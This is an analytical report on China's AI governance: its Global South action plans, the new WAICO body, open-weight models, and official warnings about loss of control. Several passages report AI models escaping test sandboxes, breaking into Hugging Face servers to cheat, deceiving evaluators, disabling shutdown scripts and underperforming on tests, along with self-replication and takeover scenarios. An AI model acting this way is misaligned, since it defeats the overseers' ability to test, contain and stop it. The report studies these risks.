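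The next text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), was broader. It came out at that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, and most of its thirteen points are about building and using AI, including data centers, open-source platforms, energy-saving chips and government services. The plan promises in its fourth point to help the Global South with "truly accessing and utilizing AI", and in its twelfth it asks leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories and training programs.

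The tenth point covers safety and is fairly specific. It calls for risk assessments, different rules for different levels of risk, shared information about threats, joint emergency response and ways to trace AI services that people misuse. The plan lists "controllability" among its aims but does not mention loss of control as a danger, or any level of capability at which development should stop. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference called the safety proposals detailed but their implementation unclear.

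The most recent plan, the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, came from a different part of the government. The NDRC and other departments released it on 17 July 2026, at the next WAIC. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight areas, and Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) gives more detail.

| Area | What the plan proposes |
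|---|---|
| Data | More high-quality data, and trusted "data spaces" for moving it across borders in selected sectors |
| Computing power | Wider access to computing services for AI |
| Ecosystems | Shared open-source AI |
| Empowerment | AI in science, manufacturing, health care, education, farming and government |
| Talent | Joint training of people with digital skills |
| Rules | Coordinated rules and technical standards |
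| Governance | Cooperation on AI safety and security |
| Ethics | Using AI for the common good |

The first five areas cover what a country needs in order to use AI, which includes data to train models, machines to run them, software to build on, uses for them and people who can operate them. The sixth area, standards, can make systems safer, but standards also determine which products work together, so a country that adopts Chinese technical standards will find Chinese equipment easier to buy. Only the seventh area is mainly about safety. The NDRC also runs AI Plus at home, and in this plan it offers other countries much the same program, including the use of AI agents. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the NDRC published ten examples of Chinese AI projects abroad alongside the plan, the third such collection in three years.

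Xi made some firmer promises the same day in a speech that Xinhua published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars over five years. He also promised centers for applying AI, to be run with six regional groupings including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and an AI weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries.

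These promises are modest. The 5,000 training places over five years, divided evenly among roughly 130 developing countries, would give each about eight a year. A weather warning can save many lives at little cost, so the MAZU warning system may matter more than the training. Xi did not promise any specific amount of computing power, which is one of the things poorer countries lack most. China is itself short of advanced chips, and it can offer seminars more easily than computing power.

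### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 as a permanent body for this work. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization is based. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Pakistan and Indonesia are among the founders, and Caixin Global (2026) also names Ethiopia and Cameroon. Russia, Belarus and Serbia are not usually considered part of the Global South, so shared politics, as well as shared need, probably explains some of the membership.

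China Central Television reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) describes the session on 6 November in which China's legislature ratified the agreement, making China the first country to do so. WAICO was still being set up four months after the ceremony. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that China would keep working to get it into operation, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, Xinhua reported.

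WAICO's legal status is much clearer than its powers. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Caixin Global notes that it operates outside the UN system. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, gives its main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a laboratory or forbid a member from training a model.

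The foreign ministry's account of the signing does not mention a budget, secretariat staff or voting rules. In August 2026 Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, wrote in its *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it. If China pays most of the costs and chooses the staff, other members will find it hard to set priorities that Beijing dislikes.

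The published aims are very general about severe risks. The ministry wrote that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and RCC listed "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI among WAICO's objectives. Neither account mentions loss of control, weapons built with AI's help, or any other way that AI could cause a catastrophe. Members could still take up these subjects later, since the goal of safe AI is broad enough to include them.

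### How invited countries have responded

Singapore has close ties to both China and the United States. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, its minister for digital development and information, told parliament that China had invited Singapore to take part and that the government was considering it. CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) also reports that ASEAN has no common position on WAICO or on Pax Silica, the AI coalition led by the United States. At least seven ASEAN countries have joined WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica.

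The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, summarizing foreign press coverage that month, gave more of the reasoning. Teo wanted AI systems to work across borders because conflicting standards would cause trouble for Singapore's companies. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought membership could give the country more say over standards if WAICO proved substantial and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy thought membership could help Singapore obtain technology it could not develop alone and depend less on the United States, but could also put its work with American partners at risk.

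According to Sun Media, Reuters reported in August that American officials were preparing to tell more than a dozen governments that joining WAICO would exclude them from Pax Silica. Kazakhstan was then the only country in both. A government that stays out of WAICO may therefore be protecting its supply of American technology, so its absence is weak evidence of what it thinks of China's proposals on access or safety.

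### Open-weight models as diplomacy

Chinese companies have strengthened this diplomacy by offering capable AI at a very low price. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others release open-weight models, so a health ministry in a poor country could install one on its own servers, train it further on medical records in a local language, and pay only for the machines and the staff. Patient data would not have to leave the country, and no foreign company could later raise the price or cut off the service.

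That independence has become more valuable as American policy has grown less predictable. Blablová mentioned short-lived export licenses for foreign access to Anthropic's models and government reviews of frontier models before release. She thought China might seem the steadier partner. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis who also wrote for the CEIAS collection, argued that Beijing wants open-weight models to become the world's default. She wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the quality of the best systems at a fraction of Western list prices. For most users in the Global South, cost and access matter more than small differences in benchmark scores.

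The same features make it awkward for China to dwell on extreme danger. Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot watch how they use it, correct a fault in every copy or switch it off. An American company that sells access over the internet can call its model dangerous and offer its own controls as the answer. China cannot offer that answer while it encourages its companies to give their models away. If its diplomats told African governments that advanced AI might threaten human survival, those governments could reasonably ask why China was handing it out. The usual remedies, such as licenses and restricted access, would also undo the openness that makes China's offer attractive.

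No Chinese official has given this as a reason for saying less about catastrophe, so it remains an inference from China's interests. It is also limited, because Beijing could accept that today's open models are safe enough to share and that some future ones would not be. The 2025 action plan leaves a little room for this, since it promises the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology resources. But it does not define "sensitive," which could cover military or commercial secrets as easily as dangerous abilities.

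Qing Yuan acknowledged some of the more ordinary dangers of open AI. Criminals have used open-source tools to mass-produce fake content, and in 2026 flaws in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments had no common rules for reporting such flaws, which delayed the response. Qing Yuan proposed developing better tools for finding flaws and sharing those tools openly, but did not mention restricting the release of models.

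### Which risks come first

In a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on AI cooperation among the BRICS group of large emerging economies, Jiang Tianjiao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of exclusion to security. They list a "security need" among the motives for cooperation, which is the need to escape developed countries' technological grip and their monopoly over rules. They use "security" to mean protection from dependence on other states, not from a model that nobody can control.

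Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* is less one-sided. It discusses the dangers of AI before turning to the divide, and singles out the threat to human survival as the more alarming one. But because rival blocs distrust each other, Qing Yuan proposed that practical cooperation start with subjects of "low sensitivity", to build trust for harder ones later: climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people. This is a sensible way to begin when governments are barely talking, but it leaves the risk with the worst possible outcome until last. Qing Yuan did not say how much trust would be enough, or what should happen if AI advances faster than trust grows.

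The argument for putting exclusion from AI ahead of catastrophic risk is serious. Exclusion already affects billions of people, whereas an AI catastrophe may never occur. A clinic that cannot afford a tool for reading X-rays loses patients this year. And a government with no AI specialists can do little about frontier risk, because it has no frontier developers to regulate.

The argument is weaker as a reason to leave catastrophic risk for later. Qing Yuan wrote that the gravest risks cross borders, so a country that never built a frontier model could still suffer from one, probably with fewer doctors and engineers to limit the damage. Help with access can also include help with safety. The 2025 plan includes platforms through which countries could recognize each other's safety assessments. If China trained foreign officials to test models and gave them the computers to do it, they would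 be better able to use AI and to refuse dangerous systems, including Chinese ones.

### What the critics say, and what developing countries ask for

Critics see the talk of access as a way to gain influence. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in the CEIAS collection that China is building its own institutions alongside existing ones to make state control of information look normal. WAICO could help do this without replacing the UN, by training officials and bringing governments together until Chinese practice became accepted practice, which members could then promote elsewhere. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (Milev, 2026) similarly argues that the organization needs no authority to shape how the world uses AI. Caster admitted that China's bid for leadership was still mostly an ambition.

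Blablová was more doubtful that WAICO would directly shape principles much. To her, it seemed mostly to group together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expected Beijing to gain a reliable group of supporters at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI, with norms spreading through the technology itself. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) similarly describes the NDRC's plan as "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", although the plan never names WAICO. If this is right, WAICO's first tasks come from an agency responsible for economic growth.

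The accusation that China is building a market is plausible, but García Herrero notes that nobody can charge much for a model anyone can download, and that fierce competition has already left Chinese developers with thin profits. Any commercial gain would have to come mainly from what countries buy along with the models, such as cloud services, chips and equipment.

The criticism of weak safety content has better support. Blablová cited studies in which the safeguards of some leading Chinese models were easier to get around, or "jailbreak", than those of comparable Western models. A government that installs such a model gets the same weakness, and often has no specialists who could detect it. She also thought WAICO could reduce the problem by encouraging stricter testing, which its published functions don't rule out.

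The main reply to the critics is that developing countries want what China is offering. Academics interviewed for Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* were split over the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but it could both narrow the divide and expand China's influence. A training course, for example, may serve Beijing's interests and still be useful to the person who takes it. Hao (2026), in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, argued that WAICO could lower the cost of adopting AI if it brings compatible standards and wider access to technology.

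Some of the statements from member countries carry less weight than Beijing gives them. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution, but he was speaking as a guest at the launch, and the report comes from Chinese state media (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). RCC welcomed WAICO because it would consider countries that are still building their digital abilities as well as advanced ones. However, six of RCC's members, including Russia, had just signed the agreement.

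Kazakhstan's decision to join both WAICO and Pax Silica is more convincing than what its president said. It acted like a country that wants technology from whoever will supply it, without accepting either side's view of AI. The UN resolution is also better evidence than the speeches, because support for it went well beyond China's partners. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", though taking part would also let poorer countries ask for stricter rules.

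Singapore has already done so. It is much richer than most of the countries China has in mind, but it is a small state that depends on frontier models built by others. In late September 2026, weeks after Teo's statement about WAICO, the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used Singapore's UN address to propose common rules for AI, shared testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI's risks (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

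## The official warnings that AI could escape human control

While Chinese diplomats told developing countries that the great danger was exclusion, officials at home described AI that copies itself, gathers resources and competes with humans for control. A technical committee first set out this scenario in September 2024. By November 2026, Xi had called for AI to stay under human control, and *Qiushi* had raised the possibility of a threat to human survival. Over these two years, the descriptions of the danger became more concrete, but the remedies hardly changed.

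### Self-replication and power-seeking in the 2024 framework

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drafted the country's AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the CAC and released the first version on 9 September 2024. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) explains that the drafters separated risks built into the technology from those that come from its use or misuse. They considered many risks, including that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans.

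TC260 could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. With money or computing power, a system could run copies of itself, so switching off one copy would no longer stop the others. Influence over people or infrastructure would make the remaining copies harder to switch off. None of this requires self-awareness. A system only needs a goal and enough understanding to see that it will fail if someone shuts it down.

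In a 2019 white paper, TC260 worried that the autonomy of algorithms could lead to "self-improvement". The 2024 framework also described what a self-improving system might do next.

The framework is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. The English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025) calls for developers, service providers and users each to take responsibility for safety, backed by government oversight, industry self-regulation and public scrutiny, and for countries to share good practice. Officials tied the framework to Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so foreign governments were part of the audience from the start. The framework's measures are ordinary tools for managing a new industry, and it is hard to see how they would stop an AI system that was already copying itself.

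The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is also broader than the English one. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, it covers both a machine that stops following its rules and people who can no longer manage the machine. An agent that deletes the wrong files counts as *shikong* even if its owner can stop it at once. Readers of these warnings therefore have to check whether each one refers to a malfunction or to something humans could not reverse.

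### The sudden "leap" of the 2025 version

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Research organizations and leading companies helped draft it, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). Version 2.0 keeps the scenario of self-replication and power-seeking but adds that AI might first make a sudden "leap" in intelligence, larger than anyone expected.

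The usual remedies, monitoring and early warning, work only if a system becomes dangerous slowly enough for people to notice and respond. A leap would remove that time. The standard argument for why one might happen is that AI could speed up its own development. Suppose developers need 12 months to double a model's abilities, and each new model halves the time needed for the next doubling. The doublings would come after 12, 18, 21 and 22.5 months, with all later ones before the end of the second year. A regulator who tested models once a year would find one doubling at the first test and a runaway process at the second. In practice, a shortage of chips or slow experiments could break the pattern early.

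Version 2.0 also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary that the CAC later posted on its website described this as a guard against a loss of control that threatened human survival and development, The Straits Times reported. The regulator had therefore posted a warning about human survival before *Qiushi* published one, though in an outside expert's words.

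In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, foreign specialists Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in China about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage, consistent with the most severe tier in China's disaster-relief plan. AI could cause one by giving malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or by escaping its makers' control and gathering resources. According to the paper, TC260 had already acknowledged both dangers and called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risk.

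Officials introduced the document to the public in much calmer terms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* quotes an official at the national computer emergency response center who praised it for following global trends and balancing innovation with governance.

### Xi's Shanghai speech

Xi gave the idea of human control far more authority on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before foreign leaders and the UN Secretary-General. The first of four questions he said humanity had to answer was how to "get along with thinking machines". Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, spoke first about openness and innovation, then called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He listed the same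 remedies as in April 2025, when he had told the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks, and now said they were meant to ensure that AI is "always under human control".

This goes further than his earlier language. In 2018 and 2025, Xi wanted AI to be "controllable", a standard a company might meet by building in an off switch. If AI must *always* stay under human control, a single system that escaped would break the rule, even if it had an off switch.

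*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also quotes Xi as saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI is advancing so fast. MIRI, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, took the speech as one of several signs that China is willing to coordinate with other countries.

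Some of Xi's vocabulary came from the standards committee TC260, which uses "inherent" and "secondary" as two of its categories of risk. Its 2026 framework puts escape from human control in the "secondary" category, along with AI's effects on society, the environment and ethics, so Xi's phrase probably covers that risk. This is some evidence that ideas from a low-ranking technical text can reach the top of the system.

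But Xi immediately added that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is Beijing's complaint about American export controls. He wanted countries to keep AI under human control without citing security to restrict one another. His remedies don't specify who would judge whether a system is under control, or what should happen to one that isn't.

### "Never" refusing AI: the July commentary

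OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models were responsible for a mid-July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) discussed the case on *Qiushi*'s website on 24 July, a week after the speech, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong Yan was writing for ordinary readers, and joked that the culprit had soon been turned in but was not a person. A web commentary also has less authority than an essay in the printed journal.

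OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, researchers relaxed the models' safety restrictions but gave them no direct internet access. The models used a flaw to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. A UN scientific panel reviewed the incident in September, and the Chinese portal Sina reported that the agent had also deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating.

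Zhong Yan concluded from this that an AI system's actions can have unsafe results even if everything it writes is safe, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to something its designers never imagined. For the same reason, checking a chatbot's answers, which is where the CAC has the most experience, gives little protection against an agent.

Zhong Yan presented both sides of the debate over whether AI could escape control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thought people who fear a takeover are projecting human behavior onto machines. Zhong Yan indirectly leaned toward Hinton's view, writing that more and more people see loss of control as a "real" risk rather than science fiction.

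Zhong Yan continued that the response should never be to refuse to develop and use AI (决不是拒绝发展和使用人工智能), and that countries should speed up governance while they go on developing it. Few people hold the position that Zhong Yan rejected. Someone who wants to slow down frontier AI may be happy to keep using existing systems. Zhong Yan did not discuss intermediate options, such as delaying a model until it passes a test or avoiding one dangerous ability.

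Zhong Yan asked the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology cautiously, add guardrails to their models and deploy frontier models safely. For agents, this included setting clear limits on what they may decide and keeping a record of what they do. A company that postponed a risky release could reasonably claim to be following this advice.

Zhong Yan criticized the European Union for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation, and the United States for relying on the market and neglecting safety, and presented the break-in as proof of the American mistake. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, at the British AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported. The incident suggested that weak containment was not only an American problem, though no break-in at another company was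 reported.

### Self-acceleration and deception in the 2026 version

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The drafters included a CAC research academy, the CAC's data and technology center, and other institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

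TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control. The two earlier versions placed the dangerous developments in the future, whereas this one describes the acceleration as under way but treats its outcome as an open question.

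The document contains a full English version. In the newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) took this as a sign that Beijing wanted Western readers to see it.

The drafters also gave examples of unintended model behavior from industry reports, without naming the companies. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and changed or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Others broke out of a test environment and into a real outside system to raise their scores, which matches the attack on Hugging Face.

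TC260 concluded that such behavior makes AI harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. If a model can detect a test, a good result may only show how it behaves under observation, which is an especially serious problem for a policy built on monitoring.

In another passage, the drafters describe an agent that has a legitimate task but decides on its own to attack a computer system to complete it. In severe cases, they write, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. This could happen even if neither the operator nor, in any human sense, the agent had bad intentions.

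As in the first version, the opening principles give development and security equal weight and then favor innovation, which TC260 calls the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of the committee's work, so officials can quote it to support either approving a project or stopping it.

The drafters would give companies room for mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new products under supervision. They also ask for timely action against risks to the public, national security and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). They use the same Chinese word, *shaxiang* (沙箱), for regulatory sandboxes and for the isolated test environments that models have escaped from. A regulatory sandbox for powerful agents would depend on isolated test environments that can contain them.

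TC260 wants people to "actively study" consensus guidelines on catastrophic risk. It had called for these guidelines by 2025, and a year later they were still a subject for research.

The principle about preventing loss of control also changed in emphasis. It now begins with misbehaving agents and then repeats Xi's July sentence about human control. A commentator on the CAC's site had explained the 2025 version in terms of threats to human survival, but the new one clearly includes more ordinary failures. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview with China's state broadcaster. Wen said that since late 2025 models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that their online actions can now have physical effects. TC260 devoted a separate appendix to managing the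 risks of agents.

TC260 also acknowledges weaknesses in open models, including safety mechanisms that users can remove. But it criticizes closed models too, because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safety rules. The same chapter lists foreign export controls as a risk because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Export controls and models that resist shutdown both appear under the heading of "inherent" risks, which makes it harder to tell which TC260 considers more urgent.

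Wen said that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it to judge companies. In a longer version of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he recommended a "dynamic balance" in which safety measures become stricter as the risk rises and looser as it falls. He did not expect this to suppress innovation, because an unsafe innovation can do more harm than good. This reasoning could justify stopping a project if the risk was high enough.

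China still lacks some of the tests it needs. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said in 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the country urgently needed regular expert testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Its regulators are probably even less prepared to detect a model that hides its abilities, which is harder to test for.

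### The sentence about human survival

Qing Yuan's essay appeared on 16 November 2026 in issue 22 of *Qiushi*, which did not give the author's post or institution. Qing Yuan first sets out the challenges of governing AI, then criticizes existing international arrangements and makes recommendations. The warning about survival is in the first part, in a paragraph on cross-border risks.

Qing Yuan's paragraph begins with faked recordings of politicians, then moves on to attacks on water and power systems and to autonomous weapons, which leave commanders less time to decide and could turn a miscalculation into a wider war. "Even more alarming" (更令人警惕的是), Qing Yuan writes, frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that there might even be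 major risks that threaten human survival.

In the Chinese text, Qing Yuan states as a fact that the signs exist (已有), treats the change in goals as possible (有可能), and is more tentative about the threat to survival (甚至可能, "might even"). Qing Yuan gives no example of the signs, but the cases TC260 had described two months earlier would fit.

Qing Yuan then argues that no country can handle these risks alone because they spread quickly across borders. The essay's next paragraph is about the AI divide, and Qing Yuan does not mention human survival again. The warning serves mainly as an argument for international cooperation.

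The advice that best matches the warning is in the last part's paragraph on flexible governance. Qing Yuan rejects a single model of regulation for every country and says governments should leave "reasonable" room for industry to experiment, let AI benefit the wider economy, and draw safety red lines that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan then repeats, almost word for word, Xi's July sentence about laws, monitoring and human control, and his objection to stretching the concept of national security, which Beijing calls over-securitization (泛安全化). The last proposal is to begin cooperation with low-sensitivity subjects, such as weather warnings.

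The red lines may be the most important item in the essay, but Qing Yuan doesn't say where they are. A red line could forbid a particular use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It could also stop developers from training a model beyond a certain level of ability, which would be a real change for a development-first policy. Qing Yuan asks for room to experiment in the same sentence as the red lines, so officials are more likely to think of them as limits that leave a wide range of AI work permitted.

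How alarming the warning is depends partly on the translation of *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发). *Zhineng* means intelligence, and *baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, a war breaking out or a sudden surge in growth. The technical translation is "intelligence explosion", but the phrase could also be translated more loosely as a "boom" or "surge" in AI, which need not involve self-improvement. Qing Yuan did not use *baozha* (爆炸), the more literal Chinese word for an explosion.

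The technical translation fits the essay better. Qing Yuan wrote one paragraph earlier that advanced agents already show signs of continuous "self-evolution" (自我进化), and that the limits of their abilities are hard to predict with traditional tests. TC260 had also just written about recursive self-improvement. Diverging goals are a familiar part of the argument about intelligence explosions, which Gao Wen and his co-authors had made in 2021. But Qing Yuan never defines the term, so the translation is a judgment.

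The warning would still be serious under the looser translation. If *baofa* means only that AI is advancing fast, the kind of progress Beijing is promoting now could threaten survival without any special turning point.

### Strong language or a change of policy?

Matt Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet holds up well against the earlier texts.

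| Date | Text | Described as already happening | Described as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | – | AI replicates itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | – | A sudden leap in intelligence comes before this |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Very fast progress | Loss of control |
| July 2026 | Zhong Yan's commentary | Models escape a test and break into a company's servers | A complete loss of control |
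| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Self-acceleration; models that deceive testers and resist shutdown | Progress beyond human control; risks to human survival |
| November 2026 | Qing Yuan's essay | Signs of escape from human constraints | Unexpected goals; a threat to human survival |

Framework 3.0's warning comes closest to the one in Qing Yuan's essay, but it comes from a standards committee, which ranks well below the Party theory journal that published the essay. Xi, who ranks above both, used milder language.

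There is also good evidence for the more cautious reading, that a journal published an essay and policy stayed the same. The warning takes up one sentence in a long essay on international cooperation, and it does not require any ministry or company to act. Most of the remedies come from Xi's speech. Other senior figures were worried about different dangers, such as the state security minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote in September about the risk that advanced American models pose to China's infrastructure.

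The two readings are compatible, because Sheehan was judging the language and the cautious reading is about policy. The essay probably makes it easier for Chinese officials and scientists to talk about human survival, since they can now cite a Party journal. The Party repeats its fixed phrases exactly, so a stronger sign would be the words "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存) in a speech by Xi or a plenum decision. It would be even stronger evidence if a ministry defined one of Qing Yuan's red lines.

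### Scientists who warn in their own names

Some Chinese scientists had given similar warnings much earlier. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. He argued that people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and he asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI.

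On 9 January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), or "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", a dialogue between Zeng and the newspaper's commentator Peng Fei. Peng began by contrasting people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The dialogue reached a large domestic audience ten months before Qing Yuan's essay. But Zeng appeared as an outside expert, so the newspaper could raise the subject without committing the leadership to his views.

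Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, have worked mainly with foreign colleagues. In 2023 they started the International Dialogues on AI Safety with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants signed a statement warning that non-state groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. They asked countries to cooperate against AI cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

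These are requests to prevent people from misusing AI, which is a different problem from AI escaping human control. They are easier for governments to accept because neither Beijing nor Washington wants criminals to have such tools. Stopping an AI system from escaping could require governments to limit what their own companies build.

Leading Chinese AI thinkers can also discuss these risks with foreign institutes through the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one (人工智能发展与安全研究网络), so foreign partners and Chinese officials can each see their own priority listed first.

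Scholars and the people who write standards also overlap. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence, lists a contributor from the China Electronics Standardization Institute alongside philosophers and legal scholars. These contacts may help explain how academic ideas such as recursive self-improvement end up in official frameworks.

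People in Chinese industry are divided. Thorbecke cites a paper co-written by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, that calls the behavior of agents potentially "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks", though he also saw a need for balance. That would mean building dangerous systems and then learning from them. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that China is further along in self-improving AI than many people in the West realize, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. If she is right, Chinese companies will face these risks without speeding up.

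## The charge that calls to slow AI are meant to contain China

Chinese officials who accept that AI could escape human control don't necessarily trust the Americans who warn about it. In an essay in September 2026, the head of a leading American AI company asked the whole industry to slow down and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Many Chinese readers took the chip request as evidence that the call to slow down was also meant to contain China.

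### What Amodei asked for

The argument began inside Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favor of slowing AI down.

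In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and it could develop faster than people could learn to understand and control it. Second, he was alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

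By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. Developers would take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
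3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

An extra year or two, he thought, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

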